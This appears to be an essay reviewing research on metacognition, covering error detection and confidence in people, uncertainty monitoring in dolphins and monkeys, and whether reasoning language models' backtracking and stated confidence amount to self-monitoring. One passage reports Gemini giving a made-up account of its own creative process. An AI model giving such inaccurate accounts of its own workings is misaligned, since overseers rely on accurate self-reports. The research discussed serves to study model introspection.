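People often notice their mistakes without being told. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt asked young adults to report their errors in a simple task done quickly. When they had a second to respond, they reported 79% of their errors, and each report took about 700 milliseconds. Correcting an error took only about 250 milliseconds.

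One explanation is that the brain compares each response with a record of the correct one. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, argue that it could detect errors without making this comparison. They simulated a task in which people press one key if the middle letter of a row is H and another if it is S. The letters on either side may match it, as in HHH, or not, as in SHS. The simulated network has one unit for each response, and the two units inhibit each other. The researchers measured the competition between them, which they call conflict:

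Conflict = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, which is negative because they inhibit each other. With only two units, conflict is proportional to the product of their activations, so it is zero if either unit is inactive. Activations of 0.6 and 0.5 give a product of 0.30, while 0.9 and 0 give zero.

Errors occur when random noise triggers a response before the network has finished processing the letters. Continued processing then activates the correct unit while the wrong one is still active, so conflict rises just after the error. When the first response is correct, further processing only strengthens it, and most of the conflict comes before the response. A system could therefore detect errors without knowing which response was correct, by adding up the conflict after each response and signalling an error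 when the total exceeds a threshold.

Yeung and colleagues found a threshold that caught 75% of errors, with false alarms on 4.5% of correct responses. But correct responses outnumbered errors 910 to 90 in 1,000 trials, so only 62% of the alarms marked real errors. The detector did much better when it ignored the first few moments after the response, while conflict left over from correct choices was still fading. When the simulation was also set to favour accuracy over speed, the detector caught 95% of errors, and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. Rabbitt's participants detected 80% to 95% of their errors, and 7% to 9% of their error reports were false alarms.

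The timing of conflict also explains why the detector does more than respond to difficult stimuli. In the simulation, conflict after an error was higher for the easy stimulus HHH than for the harder SHS, because an easy stimulus activates the correct response faster. Earlier experiments found the same pattern in the error-related negativity, a brain response that appears within about a tenth of a second of a mistake. A signal that tracked only stimulus difficulty would show the opposite pattern.

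The simulation shows that conflict could be enough to detect errors, though Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove people detect them this way. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposes that the brain uses conflict to judge when a task needs more control. However, the detector has only one number to work with, which is a very simple version of the model that Nelson and Narens place at the meta-level.

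### Confidence and error detection

Researchers usually study confidence using difficult judgements, where people are unsure whether they were right, and error detection using easy tasks done at speed, where people usually know when they have made a mistake. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, argue that the two have much in common. They describe both using the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one of the options. People are more confident in correct choices than in wrong ones, even when the choices are equally difficult. In this model, confidence therefore cannot simply be the amount of evidence at the moment of choice, because every choice is made at the threshold and would have the same confidence.

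One solution is that evidence continues to accumulate after the choice. In an experiment that Yeung and Summerfield review, people moved a handle left or right to show which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The dots disappeared when the handle began to move, but people sometimes changed direction partway, and these changes corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them. People must have been using evidence they had already seen but not fully processed.

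Confidence and error detection may therefore form a single scale, from sure of being right to sure of being wrong. In another study in the review, people reported their errors on a difficult brightness task while the researchers varied the penalty for each kind of misreport. The reports fitted a model in which people have graded confidence, report an error when it falls below a cut-off, and shift that cut-off as the penalties change.

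People can also correct an error without noticing it. In tasks where they had to look away from a target, participants corrected all of their mistaken eye movements but detected only about half. One brain response, the error-related negativity, was just as large for undetected errors, but a later one, the error positivity, appeared reliably only for detected errors. People also slow down after errors, apparently to avoid more of them, and researchers who separate the two brain responses find this slowing only after detected errors. If self-monitoring requires awareness of the error, many corrections do not count.

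Both lines of research have mostly studied single decisions, in which a person chooses and then evaluates the choice. Yeung and Summerfield use the example of cycling along a winding road, where the rider makes a series of small adjustments and no decision has a clear end. It is not obvious how their account would apply to long activities like this.

### A worked example

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three ways of computing confidence, which differ in the information they use. Suppose dots move left or right equally often. A person receives a sample of evidence, which is −1 for left or +1 for right plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and presses "right" if the sample is above zero. This person is correct 84% of the time. On one trial the dots move left, but the sample is +0.2, so the person presses "right". A second sample of −1, with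 noise independent of the first, then becomes available.

| Model | What confidence uses | Calculation | Confidence in "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | The sample behind the choice | 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × 0.2)) | 0.60 |
| Postdecisional | That sample plus the new one, a total of −0.8 | 1 / (1 + e^(2 × 0.8)) | 0.17 |
| Second-order | The new sample, plus the fact that the person pressed "right" | Odds of e^(−2) × 0.84/0.16, or about 0.72 to 1 | 0.42 |

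In the first-order model, confidence can never be below 0.5, because if the sample had favoured "left", the person would have pressed "left". The model can therefore account for doubt about a choice, but not for a judgement that the choice was probably wrong.

The other two models can infer that the choice was wrong. The postdecisional model does this by adding further evidence about the dots. The second-order model has no access to the sample behind the choice. It uses only the fact that the person pressed "right", the person's usual accuracy, and separate evidence pointing left. Fleming and Daw show that this is the same calculation as judging another person's answer. Because the choice may have been based on strong evidence, the second-order model gives an error a lower probability than the postdecisional model does.

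With these settings, the second-order model's confidence falls below 0.5 whenever the new sample is below about −0.83. In every 1,000 decisions, that would happen in about 90 of the 159 errors and about 28 of the 841 correct choices, so roughly three-quarters of its error signals would be correct. The model can catch fewer errors the more closely the two samples agree, and none when they are identical.

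The three models are hard to tell apart by their behaviour. In all of them, average confidence rises with stimulus strength when the choice is correct and falls with it when the choice is wrong. The first-order model produces this pattern because a strong leftward stimulus leads to a mistaken "right" only when noise pushes the sample just above zero, which gives low confidence. A first-order system can therefore appear to detect its errors.

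One prediction separates them. If people use their choice of answer to judge how confident they are, their confidence ratings should distinguish right from wrong answers better when made after answering than before. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment with this result. But Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, report that signals from the response raised confidence without making it track accuracy better.

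*Knowing Ourselves Together* cites experiments in rodents and monkeys in which switching off part of the prefrontal cortex changed how well confidence tracked accuracy, but not performance on the task. This suggests that some of the computation behind confidence is separate from the decision itself. The paper adds that this computation could still be automatic and learned from rewards.

### Animals that decline difficult tests

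In 1995, the psychologist David Smith and colleagues trained a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. They then added a third paddle that the dolphin could press to replace the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely used it for the lowest tones and used it more often as tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it made the most mistakes.

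*The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (Smith, Shields and Washburn, 2003) discussed findings like these in monkeys and dolphins. *Uncertainty monitoring and metacognition by animals* (2005) describes a "strong isomorphism" between uncertainty monitoring in animals and in people. According to Science News' *Unsure Minds*, the commentators published with Smith and colleagues' article disagreed widely. Wilkins, Cardaciotto and Platek thought the comparison with human thought might be unwarranted.

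Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand*, objected that animal research had not done enough to separate monitoring from control. Two animals could be equally good at telling when they are likely to be wrong, yet the more cautious one might decline far more trials, so the number of trials an animal declines does not measure how well it monitors itself.

Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, accepts that these animals show metacognition in a broad sense, because their accuracy on a task varies and they make a second response, such as declining, that is related to that accuracy. It is still unclear what the second response depends on, and Hampton considers four possibilities.

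| What the animal responds to | In the dolphin's case | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the environment | Tones near 2,100 Hz have rarely earned a reward | Change the stimuli and see whether declining transfers immediately |
| Its own behaviour | It hesitates, and hesitation has often preceded mistakes | Offer the choice before the animal sees the test |
| Competition between responses | Neither of the main paddles attracts it strongly, so it presses the third | Offer the choice before or after the test, not during it |
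| Its own mental state | It is uncertain which tone it heard | Rule out the other explanations |

Hampton calls the first three mechanisms public, because an observer could use the same information, and the last private, because it uses information the observer lacks. For example, a psychologist can rely on public knowledge of their expertise to say they can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, but they have to search their memory to say whether they remember the title of a particular book.

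Hampton's memory experiment with rhesus monkeys, published in 2001, rules out more of these mechanisms than the dolphin study does. A monkey saw a picture and waited. On some trials it then chose between taking a memory test and receiving a less preferred food, and on others it had to take the test. Crystal (2019) explains that an animal that can tell when it has forgotten should be more accurate on tests it chooses than on tests it is forced to take. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that the monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose.

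Suppose that, after a given delay, a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four. Its accuracy on forced tests would be 70%. If it declined exactly the trials on which it had forgotten, it would get every chosen test right. If it declined because long delays usually lead to failure, it would be equally accurate on chosen and forced tests with the same delay. A difference in accuracy at the same delay must come from something that varies between trials, such as the strength of the monkey's memory. Such a difference is good evidence for a private signal, though Hampton notes that a distracting noise or itch could also serve as a cue.

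He concludes that associative learning and other public mechanisms can explain many of the animal results. Smith and Beran reply that associative mechanisms explain some important results poorly. Generalisation to new tasks is evidence against the simplest associative explanations, but it does not show that an animal examines its own mental state.

The distinction between public and private information can also be too strict. Hampton treats a response to one's own hesitation as a public mechanism. But Koriat and colleagues count control-based monitoring as metacognition. In this kind of monitoring, people judge their learning partly from their own effort, which is information an observer with a stopwatch could also use. If we accept this as metacognition in people, we need a reason to reject it in an animal that uses its own hesitation in the same way.

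### Does self-monitoring require concepts of the mind?

An animal could also respond to a private signal without representing its own mind. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* summarises the philosopher Peter Carruthers's argument that first-order explanations, which use only beliefs and desires about the world, can account for many of the animal experiments. On this view, beliefs vary in strength, and an animal can act on a weak belief without believing that the belief is weak.

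Suppose a monkey in the dot experiment earns one unit of juice for a correct choice, nothing for a wrong one, and 0.7 units whenever it takes a third option. It could choose whichever option earns the most juice on average. A sample of +0.2 makes "right" 60% likely to be correct, so choosing it earns 0.6 units on average, and the monkey takes the third option. A sample of +1.5 makes "right" about 95% likely to be correct, so the monkey chooses it. To do this, the monkey needs to represent the dots and the juice, but it does not need to represent itself as uncertain.

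Neuroscientists have tested monkeys on a similar task. In a study that Yeung and Summerfield discuss, neurons involved in the decision were in an intermediate state when a monkey took the safe option. The researchers concluded that the decision signal could explain the monkey's confidence without a separate monitoring process. Yeung and Summerfield point out that neural activity after the dots disappeared also influenced the choice, so the signal at the time of the decision may not be the whole explanation.

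Carruthers reserves "metacognition" for representing one's own mental states. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* calls this the declarative view, on which metacognition is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Another philosopher, Joëlle Proust, defends a procedural view. Proust argues that an animal can evaluate its own thinking through feelings such as effort, fluency or uncertainty without having concepts of belief or knowledge. These feelings arise from doing the task. An observer can believe that someone has forgotten a name, but only the person trying to recall it can feel that it is on the tip of their tongue.

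Infants are a useful test case because they probably have few concepts of mental states before they can speak. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* measured how willing 12- and 18-month-olds were to keep searching for a reward after a choice, and looked for the error-related negativity. Persisting longer after correct choices fits Proust's view, because the infant would be acting on a sense of how well it had chosen. But Carruthers could say that the infant only has a stronger belief about where the reward is.

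An animal's ability to detect its own errors doesn't settle the dispute either. A monkey could press "right", continue to process the dots, and come to believe that they were moving left. To detect its error, it would need to remember which way it had pressed, but not to think about its earlier belief. This is roughly what happens in Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model. Their second-order model also infers the state that led to the choice, but that inference could happen without concepts of the mind too. "First-order" therefore has two meanings. For Fleming and Daw, it means that confidence comes from the same signal as the choice, while for Carruthers it means that the animal's beliefs are about the world, not its own mind.

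### Conditions for self-monitoring

These accounts suggest four conditions that a response to uncertainty might have to meet.

| Condition | Who requires it | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The signal concerns one's own performance | Nelson and Narens, Hampton, Fleming and Daw | A record of which tone was played, with no information about whether the answer was right |
| The signal is used in control | Nelson and Narens, and Hampton, for a complete metacognitive system | A spy who knows everything but can change nothing |
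| The signal reflects more than the difficulty of the stimulus | Hampton for private metacognition, and Fleming and Daw for second-order computation | A dolphin that avoids tones near 2,100 Hz because they rarely earn a reward |
| The signal is represented as one's own | Carruthers, though Proust rejects it | A monkey that takes a safe reward because its belief about the dots is weak |

The performance condition is easy to meet in a weak sense, because any signal that tends to be higher when answers are wrong provides some information about performance. Hampton's broad definition requires little more. Fleming and Daw set a stricter condition by defining confidence as the probability that the choice was correct.

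To test whether an uncertainty signal controls behaviour, researchers need to change the signal and see whether behaviour changes. A correlation between uncertainty and extra study could arise because difficulty causes both, or because people infer uncertainty from how long they have studied. Nelson and Narens hold that, in principle, a system can monitor itself without using the result. But a signal that never affects what the system does would be hard to call self-monitoring in the sense that matters here.

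The difficulty condition has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version requires a signal that reflects more than the stimulus. Even a first-order signal can do this, because noise makes the same dots produce a sample of 0.2 on one trial and 1.5 on another. With the settings in the worked example, the evidence behind a choice has an average strength of 1.29 when the choice is right and 0.53 when it is wrong, although the stimulus is equally strong in both cases. Hampton's comparison of chosen and forced tests is a test for this kind of information. The stronger version comes from Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which the system must combine separate evidence with its own choice, so that it can conclude that the choice was probably wrong.

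Whether a system meets the ownership condition depends on what "one's own" means. On a weak reading, the signal must be about the system's own choice and affect what the system does next. Yeung and colleagues' conflict detector meets this condition when its output guides later behaviour. On Carruthers's stronger reading, the system must represent the uncertainty as a state of its own mind, and behaviour alone has not shown that any animal does this. The stronger reading would also exclude much of what people do, including correcting eye movements without noticing. It seems better to treat the stronger reading as a condition for self-knowledge, and to define self-monitoring by the weak reading and the other three conditions.

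## Does uncertainty-driven backtracking count as self-monitoring in reasoning models?

If self-monitoring requires a signal about one's own performance that reflects more than task difficulty and changes what one does next, a model that backtracks clearly meets the last requirement. The dispute is about what triggers the backtracking, which could be the entropy of the next token, the model's confidence in its answer, or a habit that tracks neither.

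### Uncertainty as an imperfect error signal

The simplest argument for calling this monitoring is that uncertainty estimates the chance of being wrong. A smoke alarm responds to smoke and sometimes goes off because of burnt toast, but we still say it detects fires. Similarly, a model that backtracks whenever it is uncertain would be detecting errors with imperfect information. Nelson and Narens did not require monitoring to be accurate, since they counted people who badly misjudged their own learning as monitoring it.

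One objection is that next-word entropy may reflect uncertainty about wording rather than correctness, as in the choice among "So", "Thus", "Therefore" and "Hence". This objection is weaker for entropy averaged over a whole response, which does separate right responses from wrong ones. But a correlation with errors is not enough to show self-monitoring. In Theron's experiment, the step number alone separated off-track steps from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.7, yet a model that rechecked its work every ten steps would not be monitoring itself.

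Confidence in the answer looks like a better candidate, but it may not be mainly about correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then asked them in a separate step whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". He compared how well confidence predicted that decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

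Gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The median gap across eight combinations of model and dataset was 0.13 for ratings in words, such as "almost certain", and 0.018 for calibrated token probabilities. Stated confidence therefore predicts whether the model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

Ratings that were only about correctness could still predict a model's decisions better than they predict whether its answers are right. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, for example, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly but predict correctness only as well as its knowledge allowed. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. Random error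 in the ratings could leave a similar remainder if that error also affected the later decision. Either way, the remainder seems to affect whether the model commits to an answer without adding much information about correctness.

However, every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 2.8 to 22.4 percentage points. The wider pattern also held in four reasoning models.

Cheng and colleagues have a similar result for the choice to stop reasoning, which resembles the choice to stand by an answer. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, latent confidence still correlated with stopping, at 0.36 in Olmo 3 and 0.58 in Qwen 3, not far below the 0.49 and 0.64 for all traces. Latent confidence therefore partly predicts when these models stop, even when they are wrong.

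### Nothing in the model has to read its entropy

A language model can backtrack without computing its own entropy, because a sampling program outside the network picks each token. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.2 and "So" has 0.8, the program will pick "Wait" about one time in five, even if nothing in the network represents the choice as uncertain. A die roll is uncertain in the same sense, so this kind of uncertainty does not by itself amount to self-monitoring.

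The reply is that models also have an internal confidence signal, and Cheng and colleagues' steering results show that changing it changes how often they reopen an answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where such a signal arises, mostly using Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The model read a question, its own answer, and a request to rate its confidence. The activation at the line break just after the answer already carried information about the rating, although the model computes that activation without access to the request. Copying the activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence. Interventions just before the answer, at the position that produces its first token, had no effect on the rating.

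Six measures derived from the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. The comparison favours the activation, which gives a probe thousands of numbers instead of six, but the result is still good evidence that stated confidence is more than a readout of token probabilities. However, stated confidence was no better at identifying errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.71 against 0.75.

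Confidence also affects behaviour outside reasoning traces. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. The recorded confidence predicted abstention, with effects about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations they tested. Steering Gemma 3 towards higher confidence reduced abstention, and steering it towards lower confidence increased it.

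That experiment used vectors only 1.5% to 6% as long as a typical activation, far smaller than those in Cheng and colleagues' main test, so an unnaturally large push is a less likely explanation. But the researchers built the direction from cases where the best answer beat the abstain option by a wide or narrow margin. The direction may therefore partly represent abstaining, which would make the steering result less surprising.

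The dice objection refutes the claim that next-word entropy is itself a form of monitoring, but not the same claim about confidence, because the network computes confidence and that confidence affects what it does.

### Does the model evaluate its own answer?

Nelson and Narens's framework requires a meta-level that evaluates what the object-level produced, so a signal that merely has effects is not enough. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for such an evaluation. Gemma 3 answered 7,227 trivia questions, choosing the most likely token at each step. The model then saw each of its answers, judged whether the answer was correct, and answered the question again.

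The model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its answers were right, it rejected about 78 wrong answers and 15 right ones per 1,000 questions. About 84% of its rejections were therefore justified, compared with 10% of the hypothetical entropy detector's flags. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

Among wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence did better (0.74), and a probe on the line-break activation did best (0.96). The researchers conclude that language models have a second-order system in Fleming and Daw's sense, in which evaluation is partly separate from the process that chose the answer.

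Every answer in that comparison was wrong, so the AUROCs measure how well each signal predicts the model's verdict, not how well it detects errors. This makes them less direct evidence of error detection than they seem. A signal for reluctance to commit, like the one Kumaran describes, would predict the verdict equally well.

The paper also argues that a first-order system could not detect its own errors, because the answer it chooses always has the highest probability. That holds when there are only two options. With many answers, the most likely one might have a probability of only 0.3, and a first-order system could conclude that it was probably wrong.

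The line-break activation provides better evidence for the second-order view because it helped predict which revisions would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.48 for the model's behavioural signals. The effect is modest, but it concerns performance and not just willingness to commit. In a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the AUROC was 0.86.

The model was also better at rejecting wrong answers it had not written than its own. Its sensitivity (where zero means no discrimination) was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers and 1.67 for its own answers. A model's own errors are probably harder to spot because they are the answers it found most likely. But the result does suggest that the model evaluates any answer in the prompt the same way. Fleming and Daw would not see this as a problem, since their second-order model treats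 judging oneself like judging someone else.

None of this involves backtracking, because the questions were factual and the model wrote no reasoning trace. The researchers hypothesize that reasoning models may have learned to act on this signal partway through a trace.

### A habit inherited from text

Another objection is that models write "wait" because the word is common in their training data, so they could reproduce the language of self-doubt without any corresponding internal state.

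In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini, Google's language model, to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini reported having read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They conclude that the report imitates the way human writers describe their work.

But the origin of a phrase doesn't determine how it is used now. Children learn to say "I'm not sure" by copying adults, and they can still use it when they are unsure. Under Comșa and Shanahan's test, a self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report, regardless of where its wording came from.

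The poem fails this test, but Comșa and Shanahan accept another example as minimal introspection. Gemini had no direct access to its sampling temperature, yet when the researchers set it low and asked whether it was high or low, the model inferred from its consistent answers that it was "relatively low". The temperature affected the text, and the model based its report on the text. At a high temperature, the same prompt led the model to deny having such a setting, so the ability was unreliable. Another reader could have made the same inference from the text, but Comșa and Shanahan's definition doesn't require privileged access to one's own states.

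There is some evidence that a sentence such as "Wait, I'm not sure about this" meets the causal part of their test. When Cheng and colleagues lowered models' confidence and had them rewrite their answer proposals, the new sentences expressed uncertainty or dropped the proposal and backtracked. When they raised confidence, the models repeated the proposal or worded it more firmly. These are illustrative examples, not a measured rate.

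Accuracy is harder to establish and seems to depend on the type of question. Boppana and colleagues found that deliberation on easy recall questions was misleading, because the models had already settled on an answer. On graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged in the text and in DeepSeek-R1's activations at about the same pace. The researchers also checked whether individual backtracks coincided with changes in the probes' output, with inconsistent results.

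If a model has low confidence in a correct answer, "I'm not sure" accurately reports its confidence, even though the doubt is misplaced. Theron's finding that stated confidence barely falls at errors is therefore evidence against error detection, but it does not show that the reports misstate the model's confidence.

### Tests that do not rely on the model's words

Because models can easily imitate introspection, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) borrows its approach from research on animals. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, so a model with a usable sense of its own confidence should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

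Ackerman tested 17 models on four question sets and controlled for features such as topic and question length. Many models tended to answer, rather than delegate, the questions they had previously got right, but the partial correlation was never above 0.3. Replacing correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5. Surface features often predicted delegation as well as the model's own record did, and nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

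The game also addresses Hampton's point that competition between responses could explain why animals decline tests. Models still succeeded in a version where they could only write whether they would answer or delegate, so that no answers competed with the choice.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without being shown that answer, and has to choose a different one. In the control, it is told only that the answer was lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best did so only about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed, on both multiple-choice sets, an effect that Ackerman's alternative explanations could not account for.

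These games are better evidence than self-reports, but we can learn little from them about reasoning models in particular. In thinking mode, models gave final answers with very low entropy, so there was little variation for the entropy test to detect. The games also don't measure backtracking.

Research on privileged access is also hard to interpret. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model does because the two learned from different data, rather than because it can inspect itself. The paper's tests found no such ability in models without special training.

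### Who monitors when a program inserts "wait"?

In some methods, an outside program decides when the model should backtrack. Suppose the program computes the entropy of each token and adds "Wait" to the trace whenever the entropy exceeds 2 nats. The model then reworks its answer. We could credit the monitoring to the program, the model or both.

The program has the best claim to being the monitor, since it reads the uncertainty signal and determines when backtracking starts. Without it, the extra rechecking would stop. A child who checks their homework because a parent noticed them hesitating is not monitoring their own work. Similarly, the model supplies the probabilities and does the rework, but it does not determine when the rework begins.

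Treating the model and the program as one system gives a different answer. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model is the object-level and the program is the meta-level. Information about entropy flows up, and the inserted word flows down. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, point out that the object-level need not represent the meta-level in this framework, so the model need not represent the program. They argue that systems which generate answers and then verify them lack explicit monitoring. They propose adding it before generation begins, but present no experiments.

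The model and the program together can therefore count as a self-monitoring system, but this is little evidence that the model monitors itself. The entropy the program reads may also reflect only a choice between wordings, in which case even the combined system has a poor signal of its performance.

The boundary between internal and external is unclear even without an added program, because ordinary sampling already happens outside the network. Raising the temperature can change how often "Wait" appears without changing the scores the network produced at that position. Comșa and Shanahan use "internal" to mean hidden from the user, and they acknowledge that the line is blurred even for people. In their temperature example, the causal path goes through the model's own earlier text. By the same reasoning, a model that writes "I'm not sure about step 3" and later returns to step 3 could be monitoring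 itself partly through its trace.

However, it matters who wrote the text. Theron's models responded to low ratings that the researcher had planted, and an inserted "Wait" could lead a confident model to write that it has doubts. That report would fail Comșa and Shanahan's test because the doubt came from the program that inserted the word.

Probes create a case in between. Boppana and colleagues used a probe on the model's activations to end the reasoning once the probe predicted the answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80% of tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. The information about the answer was inside the model, but the model was not using it to stop, a situation like that of Nelson and Narens's spy.

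A program can also do its measuring during training and then disappear. Oh and Gobet describe a method that rewards a model according to how much its reasoning z raises the probability of the correct answer y to a question x, minus a cost for each token:

R = log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | x) − γ × length

With γ at 0.001, 500 tokens that raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 receive a reward of about 1.0, while 500 tokens that raise it from 0.85 to 0.9 receive about −0.44. Models trained this way write less on easy questions. After training, the model makes any decision to stop, but it may have learned to recognise easy questions rather than to assess its own progress.

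For the question of whether reasoning models monitor themselves, it seems best to count only signals that the model uses without an added program.

### The conditions applied to models

The table applies the conditions from psychology to language models. It splits the difficulty and ownership conditions into their weaker and stronger versions.

| Condition | Evidence that models meet it | Evidence that they do not | Strength of the case |
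|---|---|---|---|
| The signal concerns the model's own performance | Mean entropy and stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.75 | Stated confidence barely moves at the first wrong step, and Kumaran found that it tracks commitment better than correctness | Moderate for whole answers, weak for single steps |
| The signal controls behaviour | Steering confidence changes how often models reopen answers, and latent confidence correlates with marker words without steering | R1-Distill's latent confidence has no link with stopping, and models keep writing on easy questions after they have settled on an answer | Strong that confidence can control backtracking, moderate that it normally does, weak for next-word entropy |
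| The signal reflects more than difficulty | Among problems with both right and wrong responses, mean entropy was usually higher in the wrong ones | Surface features often predicted delegation as well as the model's own record did in Ackerman's game | Moderate |
| The model evaluates its choice separately | In Gemma 3, the activation after an answer predicts rejections and successful revisions better than behavioural signals do | Stated confidence identifies wrong answers no better than token probabilities, and the main tests used no reasoning traces | Moderate for a separate signal, weak for one that finds errors |
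| The signal is about the model's own choice and affects what it does next | The signal appears just after the model's answer, before any request for a rating | Models also act on ratings that a researcher has planted | Moderate |
| The model represents the uncertainty as a state of its own mind | Gemini correctly inferred its low temperature, which is at most a distant relative of this ability | Gemini invented an account of how it wrote a poem | Very weak, though the definition used here does not require it |

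The rows draw on different models and tasks, and no single experiment has shown that one signal in one reasoning model both identifies errors and triggers backtracking. The best evidence of error detection comes from models answering trivia questions without a reasoning trace. The best evidence about backtracking comes from steering, which produced about as many new mistakes as corrections.

### Three positions on the evidence

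The first position is that uncertainty-driven backtracking is control without monitoring. On this view, a model has a mechanism for stopping or continuing, but that mechanism is driven by a readiness to commit, not by an assessment of whether the answer is right. Kumaran's results are the main support. Theron's results also fit, because models told to re-examine low-rated work backtracked about as often after right steps as after wrong ones.

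Readiness to commit is correlated with correctness, which is a difficulty for this position. Models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, and most of the answers that Gemma 3 rejected were wrong. Readiness to commit therefore carries some information about performance, even if it mainly tracks something else. To maintain the position, its defenders would need to show that this correlation disappears when a reasoning model backtracks.

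Others could call uncertainty-driven backtracking minimal monitoring. Yeung and colleagues' conflict detector works without any concept of error, and latent confidence could play a similar role when a model proposes an answer. Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection, quoted by Comșa and Shanahan, allows this because it requires only "a process by which a cognitive system represents its own current mental states" that the system can use to control its behaviour.

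The analogy is incomplete because the simulated conflict detector was set up to signal errors and did so fairly accurately. We know latent confidence affects backtracking, but we don't know how well it separates right proposals from wrong ones within a trace. If it does so no better than chance, backtracking would still involve control, but the case that it involves minimal monitoring would fail.

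The third position, that the answer depends on the model and the signal, fits the evidence best. Next-word entropy often reflects wording, and there is little evidence that a model uses it to decide anything. Confidence in an answer is a much stronger candidate for self-monitoring, especially in Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, where it tracks stopping without steering, unlike in R1-Distill.

The answer may even differ within a single trace. In the invented 17 × 24 example, the "Wait" after 398 would count as minimal monitoring if low confidence in 398 caused it, and that confidence was low because 398 fits the question badly. The "Hmm" after 408 would not count if the model was already confident and tried another method only because that is common in its training texts.
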